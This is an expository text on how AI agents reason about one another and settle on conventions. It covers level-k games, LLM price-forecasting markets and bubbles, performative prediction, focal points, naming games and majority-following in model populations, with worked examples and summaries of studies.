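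The hardest conditions to meet outside a simulation are a long relationship and a clear view of the other side. Kang's agents met the same partner for 200 rounds or more and saw everything it did. A shopping assistant may deal with a seller once and never learn what the seller offered to others. Developers also replace and retrain models, so an agent that has learned how one version behaves may have to start again with the next. Software that sets prices for two rival shops comes closer to meeting these conditions, since the shops' prices are often public and the programs may respond to each other thousands of times. But the theorems put no limit on how long such agents take to settle, and a developer may update either one before they do.

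## When do guesses about others' guesses steady an outcome?

The learners in the previous section had many rounds of past play to draw on. Without such a record, an agent can only reason about what the others will do, knowing that they are doing the same. In 1936 John Maynard Keynes compared investing to a newspaper contest in which readers pick the prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. To win, a reader has to pick the faces that other readers will expect others to pick.

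Economists study this problem with a number game, also called a beauty contest. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is the one closest to two-thirds of the average. If unreasoned guesses average 50, a level-1 player picks 33.3, a level-2 player 22.2 and a level-3 player 14.8. Each further step multiplies the guess by two-thirds, and the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. People usually stop well before that. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) gives 36.7 as the average first guess in Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment. In a large group with that average, the winning number is about 24.5, and a player who reasons all the way to 0 loses.

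### Feedback from forecasts to prices

Many prices also depend on what people expect them to be. Feedback is positive if a higher average forecast raises the price, as when traders buy shares they expect to rise. It is negative if a higher average forecast lowers the price, as when farmers who expect a high price plant more and the larger harvest makes the crop cheaper. The slope of the feedback, *b*, is the change in the price when the average forecast rises by 1. In the two-thirds game, the slope is 2/3.

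Suppose the equilibrium price is 60, so that a forecast of 60 comes true if everyone makes it. For other forecasts,

price = 60 + *b* × (average forecast − 60)

An agent whose first guess is 80 can work out the price that would result if everyone forecast 80, then the price if everyone forecast that new figure, and so on. The table shows the results for three slopes.

| Rounds of reasoning | Slope 20/21 | Slope −20/21 | Slope −1.2 |
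|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 1 | 79.0 | 41.0 | 36.0 |
| 2 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 88.8 |
| 3 | 77.3 | 42.7 | 25.4 |

Each round multiplies the distance from 60 by the size of the slope. With a slope of 20/21, the guesses approach 60 but take 62 rounds to get within 1 of it. With a slope of −1.2, each round moves the guess further from 60. At this slope, forecasts are wrong by 44 if everyone stops at the first guess, and by about 76 if everyone reasons three rounds deep.

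The economist Roger Guesnerie showed in 1992 that, in a market like this, people can find the equilibrium by reasoning alone only if the slope is between −1 and 1. Suppose everyone knows that all forecasts will be between 40 and 80. With a slope of 20/21, the price must then be between 41 and 79, so nobody should forecast anything outside that range. Everyone can work this out, so the range narrows again and eventually shrinks to 60. With a slope of −1.2, forecasts between 40 and 80 could produce any price from 36 to 84, so people can't rule out any of those forecasts. Even when the condition holds, the agents need to know the slope, and to know that the others know it and are reasoning in the same way.

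Agents that fail Guesnerie's condition may still reach equilibrium by learning from actual prices. Suppose the slope is −1.2, the equilibrium price is 60, and everyone moves their forecast halfway towards the latest price. A forecast of 80 produces a price of 36, so the next forecast is 58. That produces a price of 62.4, so the next forecast is 60.2. This works because the forecast and the price fall on opposite sides of 60, and the point halfway between them is closer to 60 than either. It doesn't help if the slope is above 1, because the price then lands on the same side of 60 as the forecast, but further away.

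Under negative feedback, forecasting errors can also cancel out when agents reason to different depths. With a slope of −20/21, a market split evenly between agents that reason one round and two rounds deep has an average forecast of 59.5, although no individual forecast is close to 60. If all the agents reason to the same depth, their errors don't cancel. Under positive feedback, all the guesses are on the same side of 60, so mixing depths helps little.

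The two-rule example is an extreme case of positive feedback, because everyone's best reply switches at once when the expected share on the new rule passes 60%. So agents that start from a coin toss stay with the worse rule however deeply they reason. Bank runs have a similar structure.

### How deeply language models reason about others

The effect of reasoning therefore depends on how many rounds the agents go through and how well each one judges how deeply the others reason. Teo ran the two-thirds game on Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models mostly guessed lower, as if they reasoned more deeply. But each model's guesses clustered at one or two numbers, whereas people's guesses spread over several levels of reasoning. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, only widened the cluster.

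It is hard to tell from a guess alone how many steps of reasoning a model took. The largest model guessed 44.4 at every temperature, which looks like less than one step down from 50. But 44.4 is also two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, so it could be two steps down from the highest possible guess. The 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 0.9 when Teo compressed it to four bits per parameter and about 44.5 at eight bits. Teo attributes the lower guess to the compression, even though it looks like near-perfect equilibrium reasoning.

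Teo also had the models play a repeated game in which four players decide how much of their money to put into a shared pot. People contribute less as the rounds go by, but the models' contributions mostly stayed level or rose. The largest model kept contributing at every temperature but one, even when the prompt identified the last round. Teo concludes that such models retrieve a fixed level of reasoning for each type of game and don't revise it during play. This may not apply to stronger models, since Teo cites a benchmark in which frontier models defected in the last round.

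Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested newer models on games in which each depth of reasoning leads to a different action. In one game, two players each choose a number from 50 to 70 and receive that many points. A player gets 24 extra points for choosing a number 2 below the other player's, or 8 for choosing 1 below. A player who doesn't think about the opponent picks 70, a level-1 player picks 68, a level-2 player picks 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

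When the prompt described the opponent's reasoning depth, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek v4 Pro chose the correct action in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it in only 41% to 54% of trials, but its choice was within one level of the correct one in at least 91%. The models almost always computed each best reply correctly, and their mistakes came from taking the wrong number of steps.

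The models did much worse in some games when they had to infer the opponent's depth from 30 of its past moves. The table shows the range across the four models against the opponents whose moves were least random.

| Game | Correct when told the depth | Correct when inferring it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing 50 to 70 | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Five-player ring version | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54–93% | 10–18% |
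| Dividing a sum by making demands | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |

The models can therefore reason ten steps deep, well beyond the one or two typical of people, but they often misjudge how deeply their opponent reasons. Against opponents that did not reason at all, they tended to go several steps too far. The size of the resulting error depends on the feedback. Suppose everyone else reasons one step on from a first guess of 80, and an agent wrongly assumes that they will forecast 80 itself. Its forecast is off by about 0.9 if the slope is 20/21, but by 52.8 if the slope is −1.2, because it forecasts 36 and the price is 88.8.

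People also have to guess how deeply a language model reasons. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play the two-thirds game in groups of three for a £3 prize, first against other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The average choice was 29 against people and 23 against the models, and the share of students choosing 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Of the 11 who chose 0 against the models, six said they expected the models to reason their way to 0, and four said they expected them to cooperate by choosing 0 and sharing the prize.

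Both models had chosen 50. The students' mistake did not stop them from winning, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who both choose 50. Even a player who had seen the results might not have learned that the models reasoned so little. Some of the drop may come from students having had more time to think, since they all played against people first. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the one session in which the human version of this game was also the first task, the gap shrank from 6 points to 4.1 and was no longer statistically significant.

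If people expect more reasoning from machines, that belief can move the average whatever the machines do. In the two-thirds game it brings the average closer to equilibrium, but in a market with a slope of −1.2, people who expected deeper reasoning and tried to match it would push the price further from equilibrium.

### Markets in which models forecast prices

Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, repeated a 2009 market experiment with language models. In the original, six people forecast a price for 50 rounds, and their average forecast, plus a little noise, determined the price. The price rose with the average forecast under positive feedback (a slope of 20/21) and fell with it under negative feedback (−20/21). The equilibrium price was 60 in both cases. Each forecaster earned up to 1,300 points a round, and nothing if the forecast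 was off by 7 or more. The 2025 study used six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 instead of people and told them which kind of feedback the market had.

In the market with negative feedback, people's prices settled near 60 within about ten rounds, GPT-4's within 10 to 15, and GPT-3.5's after about 25. In the market with positive feedback, people's prices usually swung widely. GPT-3.5's prices rose and fell in long, slow swings without settling, while GPT-4's soon settled slightly above 60. GPT-4's prices settled only when it could see its own reasoning from at least three earlier rounds. When it could see only one round, they did not settle in either market.

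Guesnerie's condition gives the same result for both markets because their slopes are the same size, but a shared mistake reduces earnings far more under negative feedback. If everyone forecasts 80 under positive feedback, the price is about 79 and each forecaster earns 98% of the maximum. Under negative feedback, the same forecast leads to a price of 41 and forecasters earn nothing. Agents under positive feedback therefore have little reason to correct a shared mistake, and they can do well by following the trend. Both models followed trends under positive feedback and mostly ignored them under negative feedback, much as people did.

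In the one GPT-3.5 bubble that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues examined closely, the price stopped rising when one agent lowered its forecast by 2.5, even though it had just written that it expected the price to go up further. The agent's reasoning therefore doesn't explain the change, which the researchers attribute to randomness in the model's output.

Other early results suggested that language models would make markets calmer. In *LLM Trading* (2025), Henning, Ojha and colleagues had 20 copies of a model trade an asset worth 14. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o kept the price close to 14, and even the models that produced bubbles kept it much closer to 14 than people did. But when they mixed six models in one market, one of the three runs produced a noticeable bubble.

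*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) found much larger bubbles. The researchers gave 15 models a harder version of the positive-feedback task, based on a human experiment from 2008. Six agents forecast the next period's price for 50 periods, and the current price was their average forecast plus a dividend of 3, divided by 1.05. The slope was again 20/21 and the equilibrium 60. The agents knew the dividend and the 5% interest rate, so they could calculate that the asset was worth 3/0.05, or 60, but they were not told the price formula. The researchers counted a bubble whenever the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods.

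| Agents, all of one kind | Share of runs with a bubble |
|---|---|
| o3-mini, o3, OLMO-Think, Qwen3-14B | 100% |
| People | 83% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% |
| GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash | 0%, with prices at or very near 60 |
| Seven other models | 0%, but with mostly biased forecasts |

In the larger bubbles, prices rose to more than 900, close to the maximum possible with forecasts capped at 1,000. A slope below 1 did not prevent this, because the agents kept projecting the latest prices forward instead of reasoning from one fixed guess. If the last price was 100 and everyone forecasts 115, the new price is 112.4, which seems to confirm the trend and encourages a higher forecast next time.

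### Does deeper reasoning calm a market?

The strongest evidence against this idea comes from Saxena and colleagues, who switched Qwen3-14B's reasoning mode on and off and kept everything else the same. The model formed a bubble in every run with reasoning on, and the bubbles disappeared when it was off. They suggest that a model needs some ability to extrapolate a trend before it can form a bubble, but that a more capable model works out the asset's value and forecasts 60. On this view, more reasoning first makes the market less stable and then more stable.

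The second half of that explanation has weaker support. All three models that stayed near 60 showed some knowledge of the original experiment or its result when the researchers asked, so they may have relied partly on memory. But o3 also recognised the experiment and formed a bubble in every run, so recognising it wasn't enough to prevent bubbles.

Models that were stable on their own did not reliably stabilise a mixed market. Saxena and colleagues put six different models together, only two of which formed bubbles in single-model markets. Bubbles appeared in about half of 50 runs, sometimes after 25 calm periods. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash must have abandoned their forecast of 60 in some runs, because prices rose higher than they could have if both had kept to it.

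The reason is clearer in markets with five copies of Qwen3-14B and one other agent. If five agents forecast 500 and the sixth forecasts 60, the price is still about 409, and an agent that keeps forecasting 60 earns nothing while the bubble lasts. Both GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash started at 60 and then switched to following the trend, but in different ways:

| Sixth agent | Its average earnings per period | Periods from start of bubble to peak | Periods for price to halve after peak |
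|---|---|---|---|
| Another Qwen3-14B | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 536 | 6.1 | 5.9 |

GPT-5 Mini moved gradually from the asset's value to the trend, which slowed the bubble. In its written justifications, Gemini-3-Flash described what the other agents were likely to forecast and based its own forecast on that. It earned more than both GPT-5 Mini and the Qwen agents around it, and the bubbles became sharper. The result comes from only one pairing of models, and Gemini-3-Flash sometimes used the price formula, which was not in its prompt, so its advantage did not come from depth of reasoning alone. The result still shows that an agent can anticipate others well, profit from doing so and make the market less stable.

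### When a forecast changes what it forecasts

The same feedback can arise with only one forecaster, if people act on its forecasts. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A navigation app that predicts a clear road may attract enough drivers to congest it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. Developers usually respond by retraining the model on the new data, which changes people's behaviour again. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it helped produce yields the same model.

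Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if *εβ*/*γ* is less than 1. Here *ε* limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The ratio *β*/*γ*, which depends on how the developer scores errors, limits how far the best-fitting model can move when the data shift by one unit. Their product therefore limits the size of each change in the model relative to the previous one, so the changes shrink with each retraining if the product is less than 1.

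For a forecast of a single number scored by its squared error, *β* and *γ* are equal, so the condition is that *ε* is below 1. In the price example, *ε* is the size of the slope, so this is the same as Guesnerie's condition. If a forecaster publishes 80 in a market with a slope of −1.2 and always retrains on the latest price, it will next publish 36, then 88.8, then 25.4. These numbers match those in the first table, but here they come from successive versions of a model rather than rounds of reasoning.

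A stable forecast need not be the most accurate one. Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is 0.7 + 0.2 × (*f* − 0.5), where *f* is the published forecast. The stable forecast is 0.75, because publishing it makes the chance exactly 0.75. To minimize the average squared error, however, a forecaster should publish about 0.83. The chance of heads is then only about 0.77, so the forecast is biased, but the coin is more predictable and the average error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833. A forecaster that accounts for its influence on the outcome may therefore have a reason to exaggerate.

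Some cases have no stable forecast. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. A forecaster that retrains on the latest outcome therefore alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Sharp thresholds like this are common in practice. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff.

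Farina and Perdomo found a way around this problem that works however people respond to the forecasts. The developer uses a learning method whose average regret goes to zero, keeps the successive versions of the model and picks one at random for each use. They proved that this mixture becomes stable in the weaker sense that no single fixed model would have done better on the data the mixture produced. The result also covers several forecasters that influence the same data, such as competing navigation apps.

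Like the no-regret results in the previous section, this guarantee applies to averages. In the threshold example, if a forecaster retrains on all past outcomes, its forecasts approach one half, but the outcome never stops switching between 0 and 1.

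## Which convention do AI agents settle on?

In the two-rule example, the rules have different payoffs, which agents can use to choose between them. Driving on the left is as good as driving on the right, so agents facing that kind of choice for the first time have neither payoffs nor past play to guide them. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people often solve this problem by choosing whatever stands out, which he called a focal point. Suppose two people each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if the numbers match. All 100 matching pairs are equally good equilibria, and people who choose at random match once in 100 attempts on average. In practice, many people say 1, 50 or 100, so they match far more often.

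A focal point works only if the same thing stands out to both players. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so some of what stands out to people may also stand out to them. Copies of one model should agree with each other more closely than they agree with people.

### Focal points for language models

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 20 models with participants in a 2010 experiment in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city had its own 14 multiple-choice questions. Participants were told to "pick", which meant simply choosing an answer, to "guess" what a random partner would choose, or to "coordinate" by trying to give the same answer as the partner. The score is the chance that two randomly chosen respondents agree, multiplied by the number of options. With four options, random answers score 1 and unanimous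 answers score 4. If 60% choose one answer and the rest split evenly among the other three, the score is about 1.65.

The models scored higher than people under "pick", but their lead shrank under the other two instructions. They remained competitive on the Amsterdam questions and did clearly worse than people on the Nottingham ones. Nobody told to "pick" has a reason to think about a partner, so the models' high score there shows that their answers are alike, not that they anticipate each other well. Models from the same family matched each other more often than models from different families.

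On the Nottingham questions, people used several kinds of cue, including cultural ones, while the models mostly chose an option that was structurally central in some way. Asking the models for the option most salient to people hardly raised their scores, but asking for the most culturally relevant option raised them to the human level or above.

More reasoning did not help agents coordinate either, and it sometimes made them worse at it. When Aharon and colleagues raised the reasoning level of GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, it often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on the list. The researchers had shuffled the options, so two agents that did this would usually choose different answers.

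### When the players prefer different conventions

Coordination is harder when each player prefers a different equilibrium, as in the dinner game Battle of the Sexes. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 and other early models play it for ten rounds. When both players chose the same option, the one who preferred it got 10 points and the other got 7; otherwise neither scored. People often learn to take turns, so the researchers included a simple program that alternated between the two options.

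GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round against this program, so it matched in only half the rounds and earned 50 points. Taking turns would have earned it 85. Further tests showed that GPT-4 could predict the alternation but did not act on its prediction. It coordinated better, including with human partners, when the prompt asked it to forecast the other player's move before choosing. Forecasting first also helped a newer model in Kang's tests of the same game with noisy payoffs.

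Aharon and colleagues tested GPT-oss on a related one-shot game, the Bargaining Table. Two players sit at different places on a board of discs, and each decides which of them should get each disc. If they agree about a disc, the chosen player gets its value; if they disagree, both lose 20% of that value. Every complete agreement is an equilibrium, however lopsided, because a player who assigns any disc differently turns a zero or a gain into a loss. A natural focal point is to give each disc to the nearer player.

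The researchers paired the models' choices with choices students had made in an earlier experiment. GPT-oss-120B behaved much like a player following the nearest-player rule. It earned 28.5 points on average, and its human partners earned 32.0. The smaller GPT-oss-20B also earned about 28.5, but its partners earned only 18.8. Prompting the larger model to be greedy slightly lowered its earnings, to 27.3. These results suggest that newer models can find a fair division when the layout of the board points to one, although the game did not test whether they would learn to take turns.

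### The naming game

When a population interacts repeatedly, a convention can also develop from early matches. Researchers study this with the naming game, in which randomly paired agents each choose a word and gain if the words match. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used a two-word version in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, with 100 points for a match and a loss of 50 for a mismatch. With these payoffs, an agent should choose whichever word its partner is more likely to use. Each agent saw only its own last five encounters, and the prompt did not mention a wider population.

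The researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given each of the 1,365 possible memories. They then used these probabilities to simulate large populations without running the model each time. They did this for GPT-4o, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 and Qwen QwQ-32B, using 11 pairs of socially sensitive words such as "man" and "woman". All the agents in a population came from the same model.

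Interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways:

- It amplified them. Llama and GPT-4o populations choosing between "American" and "Mexican" agreed on the word that single agents already favoured, and did so more often than single agents chose it.
- It created them. Single agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but populations agreed on "African" more often.
- It reversed them. Single agents favoured "straight" over "gay", but populations usually agreed on "gay".

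The pronoun a population settled on also depended on the model. Single agents from all four models had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", yet Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" and the other two models' populations settled on "his".

Larger populations were more predictable. This table shows how often GPT-4o populations that reached agreement chose "African" over "White":

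| Agents | Agreed on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". In Llama populations, the reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only with six or more agents, so testing only two agents would not have revealed it.

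The two-rule example shows why size has this effect. Suppose everyone chooses their first rule by tossing a coin, and the group moves to the new rule if more than 60% start on it. The chance of that is about 17% in a group of 10, 1.8% in a group of 100, and less than one in a billion in a group of 1,000. Chance can put a small group in either basin of attraction, but a large group almost always ends up in the basin that contains the even split.

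### Testing whether a consensus is stable

To explain what very large populations do, Flint and colleagues used a mean-field equation, which ignores chance and follows the share of agents in each state. A state here is one possible memory. If *x*ₖ is the share of agents with memory *k*, then

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

The first term counts the agents that lose memory *k* in a new encounter, and the double sum counts those that gain it. An agent with memory *i* meets one with memory *j* at rate *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the chance that the first agent has memory *k* afterward.

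A simplified agent makes the equation easier to follow. Suppose the words are "red" and "blue", and each agent remembers only its last encounter. After a match it repeats the word. After a mismatch it says "red" 60% of the time. If *y* is the share of choices that are "red", the equation reduces to

d*y*/d*t* = 0.2*y*(1 − *y*)

where a unit of time is one encounter per agent. The right-hand side is positive for every mixture of the two words, so "red" always spreads. If first choices are evenly split, 99% of choices are "red" after about 23 encounters per agent. The population therefore acquires a preference that no agent had at the start, because the agents respond unevenly to a mismatch.

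The same rule can lead a large population to settle on the option its agents initially choose less often. If 70% of first choices are "blue", two agents that only meet each other settle on "blue" 62% of the time, because they often both say it at once and then keep repeating it. A large population with the same first choices settles on "red".

The Jacobian is a matrix that records how each share responds to a small change in the others. Near a consensus, its eigenvalues give the rates at which small deviations grow or shrink. Every small deviation dies out if the largest eigenvalue is negative, and some grow if it is positive. In the simplified case, the largest eigenvalue is −0.2 for agreement on "red" and +0.2 for agreement on "blue", so only "red" is stable.

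Flint and colleagues found that, for most combinations of model and word pair, either only the preferred consensus was stable or consensus on either word was. When both were stable, the result depended on their basins of attraction, the sets of starting states that lead to each consensus. For Llama with "less" and "more", neither was stable, and large populations kept using both words indefinitely.

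For comparison, the researchers simulated a standard model of the naming game in which agents have a fixed preference that does not depend on memory. In this model, as Flint and colleagues describe it in a 2025 preprint, a speaker offers a word to a listener. If the listener already knows the word, both agents drop any alternatives; otherwise, the listener adds it to their vocabulary. The model reproduces amplification but not the other two effects, so they depend on how language models react to their history.

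The results come from a simple task in which any agent can meet any other and all use the same model. Group size had similar effects when agents also exchanged short justifications, but the researchers did not test groups that mixed different models. They use "misalignment" to mean a gap between what individual agents prefer and what the group chooses, which need not involve any conflict with human values.

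### Groups that can see the majority

Agents in the naming game know only what their recent partners chose. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, studied agents that see everyone's current choice. Each agent starts with one of two meaningless labels. One agent at a time sees a list of all the others and their labels, then chooses again. It has no memory and gets no reward for agreeing, and the prompt does not tell it to follow the majority. The researchers kept swapping the labels to cancel out any preference for either one.

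Let *m* be the share of agents with the first label minus the share with the second, so that *m* is 0 at an even split and 1 or −1 when everyone agrees. The chance that an agent chooses the first label was close to

*P*(*m*) = (tanh(*βm*) + 1)/2

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The same curve describes how atoms in a simple model of a magnet line up with one another. The number *β*, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At *β* = 0 it chooses at random. Faced with a 60–40 split, an agent joins the majority about 55% of the time if *β* is 0.5, 60% if it is 1 and 65% if it is 1.5. A majority therefore grows only if *β* is above 1. The curve fitted nine of ten models, the exception being GPT-3.5 Turbo, which went slightly against small majorities.

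A majority force above 1 is not enough for full agreement. In a group of 50 with *β* = 1.5, the majority stops growing when an agent's chance of choosing its label equals the share that already has it. This happens when *m* = tanh(1.5*m*), where *m* is the majority's share minus the minority's. The solution is *m* ≈ 0.86, which puts 46 to 47 of the 50 agents in the majority. Even if all 50 agreed, each agent that chose again would have a 4.7% chance of leaving the majority. Over the next 50 choices, about 2.4 agents would leave on average, and the chance that none did is only 9%. In the long run, the whole group would agree only about 5% of the time.

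An agent leaves a unanimous group of *N* with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(2*β*)), so the expected number of departures in *N* choices falls to about one when *β* reaches (ln *N*)/2, which is 1.96 for a group of 50. De Marzo and colleagues derived the same threshold from the size of random fluctuations. The time a group needs to agree rises only with the logarithm of its size above this threshold but exponentially below it, so large groups below it never agree in practice.

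For most models the majority force weakened as the list of agents grew longer, while the threshold rose. Each model therefore has a critical group size at which the two meet:

| Model | Critical group size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000, the largest size tested |

Models with higher scores on a general knowledge test had larger critical sizes. The researchers compare these sizes with the 150 to 300 members typical of informal human groups, but people in such groups have to maintain relationships, while these agents only read a list. *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, the version published in *Science Advances*, covers the same model families. It also gives the same critical sizes, according to Öz (2026) in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling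 Them To*.

Group size thus has opposite effects in the two kinds of experiment. In the naming game, an agent remembers five encounters however large the population is, so adding agents only reduces the effect of chance. When agents see everyone, a larger group also means a longer list, and agents follow the majority less closely.

### Majorities that the members disfavour

Real options are rarely meaningless labels. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran similar experiments with 100 pairs of opinions and nine mostly newer models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 3. They added a bias, *h*, to the curve:

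*P*(*m*) = (tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1)/2

An agent with a positive bias responds as if the first opinion had more support than it does. Suppose *β* is 2 and the bias *h* is 0.2. At an even split, each agent chooses the first opinion 69% of the time, and a large group moves towards it. But if more than about 72% of the group start with the second opinion, the majority force outweighs the bias, and the group settles with about 94% holding the second opinion. At this value of *β*, a group can settle on the opinion it is biased against whenever the bias is smaller than about 0.27.

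By this test, more than 60% of the opinion pairs could trap groups of Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60% for Gemini and 30% for GPT-5 mini. Fifty Gemma agents that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always moved towards self-identification. When 90% of the agents started with biological sex classification, nearly all groups stayed there. Gemma groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels moved to renewable energy from every starting point.

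Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes this as evidence that models can adopt unsafe values. The experiment shows something narrower, because the researchers counted a group as misaligned if it settled against its own bias, whichever opinion that was, and the pairs of opinions included cats against dogs and mandatory against voluntary voting. The researchers also set up the lopsided majorities themselves. The models ran with reasoning off or at its minimum, and an agent did not see its own previous opinion, so it had little to weigh against the opinions it was shown. A companion study, which Dolan also describes, found that models conform even to majorities that give plainly wrong answers.

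### Following a majority and predicting one

These majority experiments measure how agents react to what others have already chosen. An agent that reads a list of labels has no partner to match and no payoff to gain, so it doesn't need to predict anything. De Marzo told Dolan that majority-following "says nothing about division of labor or reasoning about others' intentions".

The naming game gives agents more reason to predict, because they earn points by matching their next partner. The prompt asks the model to forecast what "Player 1" will choose, but Player 1 is the agent itself. A model that repeats the most frequent word in its memory could also behave much like one that forecasts its partner's choice. The focal-point questions offer no history to copy, but similar models can agree without anticipating each other. Akata's alternating program distinguishes prediction from copying more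 clearly, because matching it requires an agent to choose the opposite of what it has just seen.

The difference matters when a convention is changing. Suppose the share following the new rule in the two-rule example has risen from 43% to 49% to 55%. An agent that responds to the current share keeps the old rule, because 55% is below the critical 60%. An agent that extends the trend expects 61% and switches. If enough agents do this, the forecast comes true sooner. The agents of De Marzo and colleagues could not extend a trend, because they saw only the current list and had no memory of earlier ones.

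## What does it take to overturn a settled convention?

In the two-rule example, anyone who abandons the old rule alone does worse, so the rule lasts until many people abandon it at about the same time. They might do so by accident, if enough of them make the same mistake, or because they all come to expect the change. A committed group that follows the new rule regardless of the consequences can also get the others to switch. Researchers have measured how large such a group must be, first among people and then among language models.

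### Change by accident

Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, studied players who know little about one another. Each chooses the best reply to an incomplete record of earlier play, and occasionally makes a mistake. When mistakes are very rare, the players typically spend almost all of their time in the long run at one equilibrium, which game theorists call stochastically stable. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, reached a similar result for a finite population in which successful strategies spread and random changes never stop. In games like the two-rule example, the stochastically stable equilibrium is the risk-dominant one, which here is the old rule.

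The population follows the old rule most of the time because fewer mistakes are needed to reach it. More than 60% of people must make a mistake at once to establish the new rule, but only a little over 40% must do so to restore the old one. Suppose 11 people choose again in every round. Each picks the better reply to the previous round's choices, but errs 1% of the time. Switching to the new rule takes seven mistakes in one round, which happens about once in 310 billion rounds, while switching back takes five, which happens about once in 23 million. The group therefore spends more than 99.99% of its time on the old rule, although everyone would get more under the new one.

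Accidents alone are unlikely to overturn a convention in a large group. At one round a second, the group of 11 would keep the new rule for about nine months on average. A group of 101 would need 41 mistakes in the same round, which would almost certainly not happen in the lifetime of the universe.

The calculation also assumes that people err independently, but copies of a program that receive the same input may err together. If all 11 always made the same mistake together, a single shared error would be enough to switch the group from either rule to the other, and the old rule would lose its advantage.

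### Change by expectation

People in these models respond only to the past. In *History vs. Expectations*, Krugman (1989) asked what happens when people also look ahead. In his model, each worker in a small country produces one of two goods. One sector always pays a wage of 1. In the other, productivity rises with the number of workers, so the wage is below 1 if nobody works there and above 1 if everyone does. The country can therefore specialise in either good.

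Economists usually assumed that workers move gradually to whichever sector currently pays more, so the starting point determines the outcome. Krugman objected that workers would move slowly only if moving were costly. Anyone who pays to move will care about future wages, which depend on where other workers go.

Let *L* be the number of workers in the sector with the variable wage, and *L*\* the number at which both sectors pay the same. Let *q* be the present value of the future wage gap between the sectors. Then

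d*L*/d*t* = *γq*

d*q*/d*t* = *rq* − *β*(*L* − *L*\*)

where *r* is the interest rate, *γ* measures how fast workers move, and *β* measures how much each extra worker raises the wage. If *r*² is less than 4*βγ*, there is a range of starting points from which the country can end up specialising in either good, depending on what people expect. Krugman calls this range the overlap. Outside it, history decides. In Krugman's numerical example, with *β* = 1 and *r* = 0.1, the overlap disappears when *γ* falls to 0.0025 and covers every starting point when *γ* is high enough. Expectations matter less when workers move slowly or discount the future heavily, because current wages then make up most of what a move is worth.

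Inside the overlap, workers may stay out of the better-paid sector for a long time because they expect everyone to start moving to the lower-paid one at some unknown date.

### Working through the two-rule example

*An Approach to Equilibrium Selection* (Matsui and Matsuyama, 1995) studies two-player games with two options, in which rational players look ahead but must keep each choice for a short time before revising it. According to *Monotone Methods for Equilibrium Selection under Perfect Foresight Dynamics* (Oyama, Takahashi and Hofbauer, 2003), when this delay matters little, a population can move from the risk-dominated convention to the risk-dominant one but not back.

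In the two-rule example, suppose each person can revise at random moments, on average once per unit of time, and discounts later payoffs at rate *r*. Everyone follows the new rule, but everyone expects that whoever revises from now on will choose the old one. After time *t*, the share still on the new rule will be *e*^(−*t*). A person who is revising now should give less weight to later moments, both because of discounting and because they may have revised again by then. The weighted average share on the new rule is

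*p* = (1 + *r*) ∫₀^∞ *e*^(−(1+*r*)*t*) *e*^(−*t*) d*t* = (1 + *r*)/(2 + *r*)

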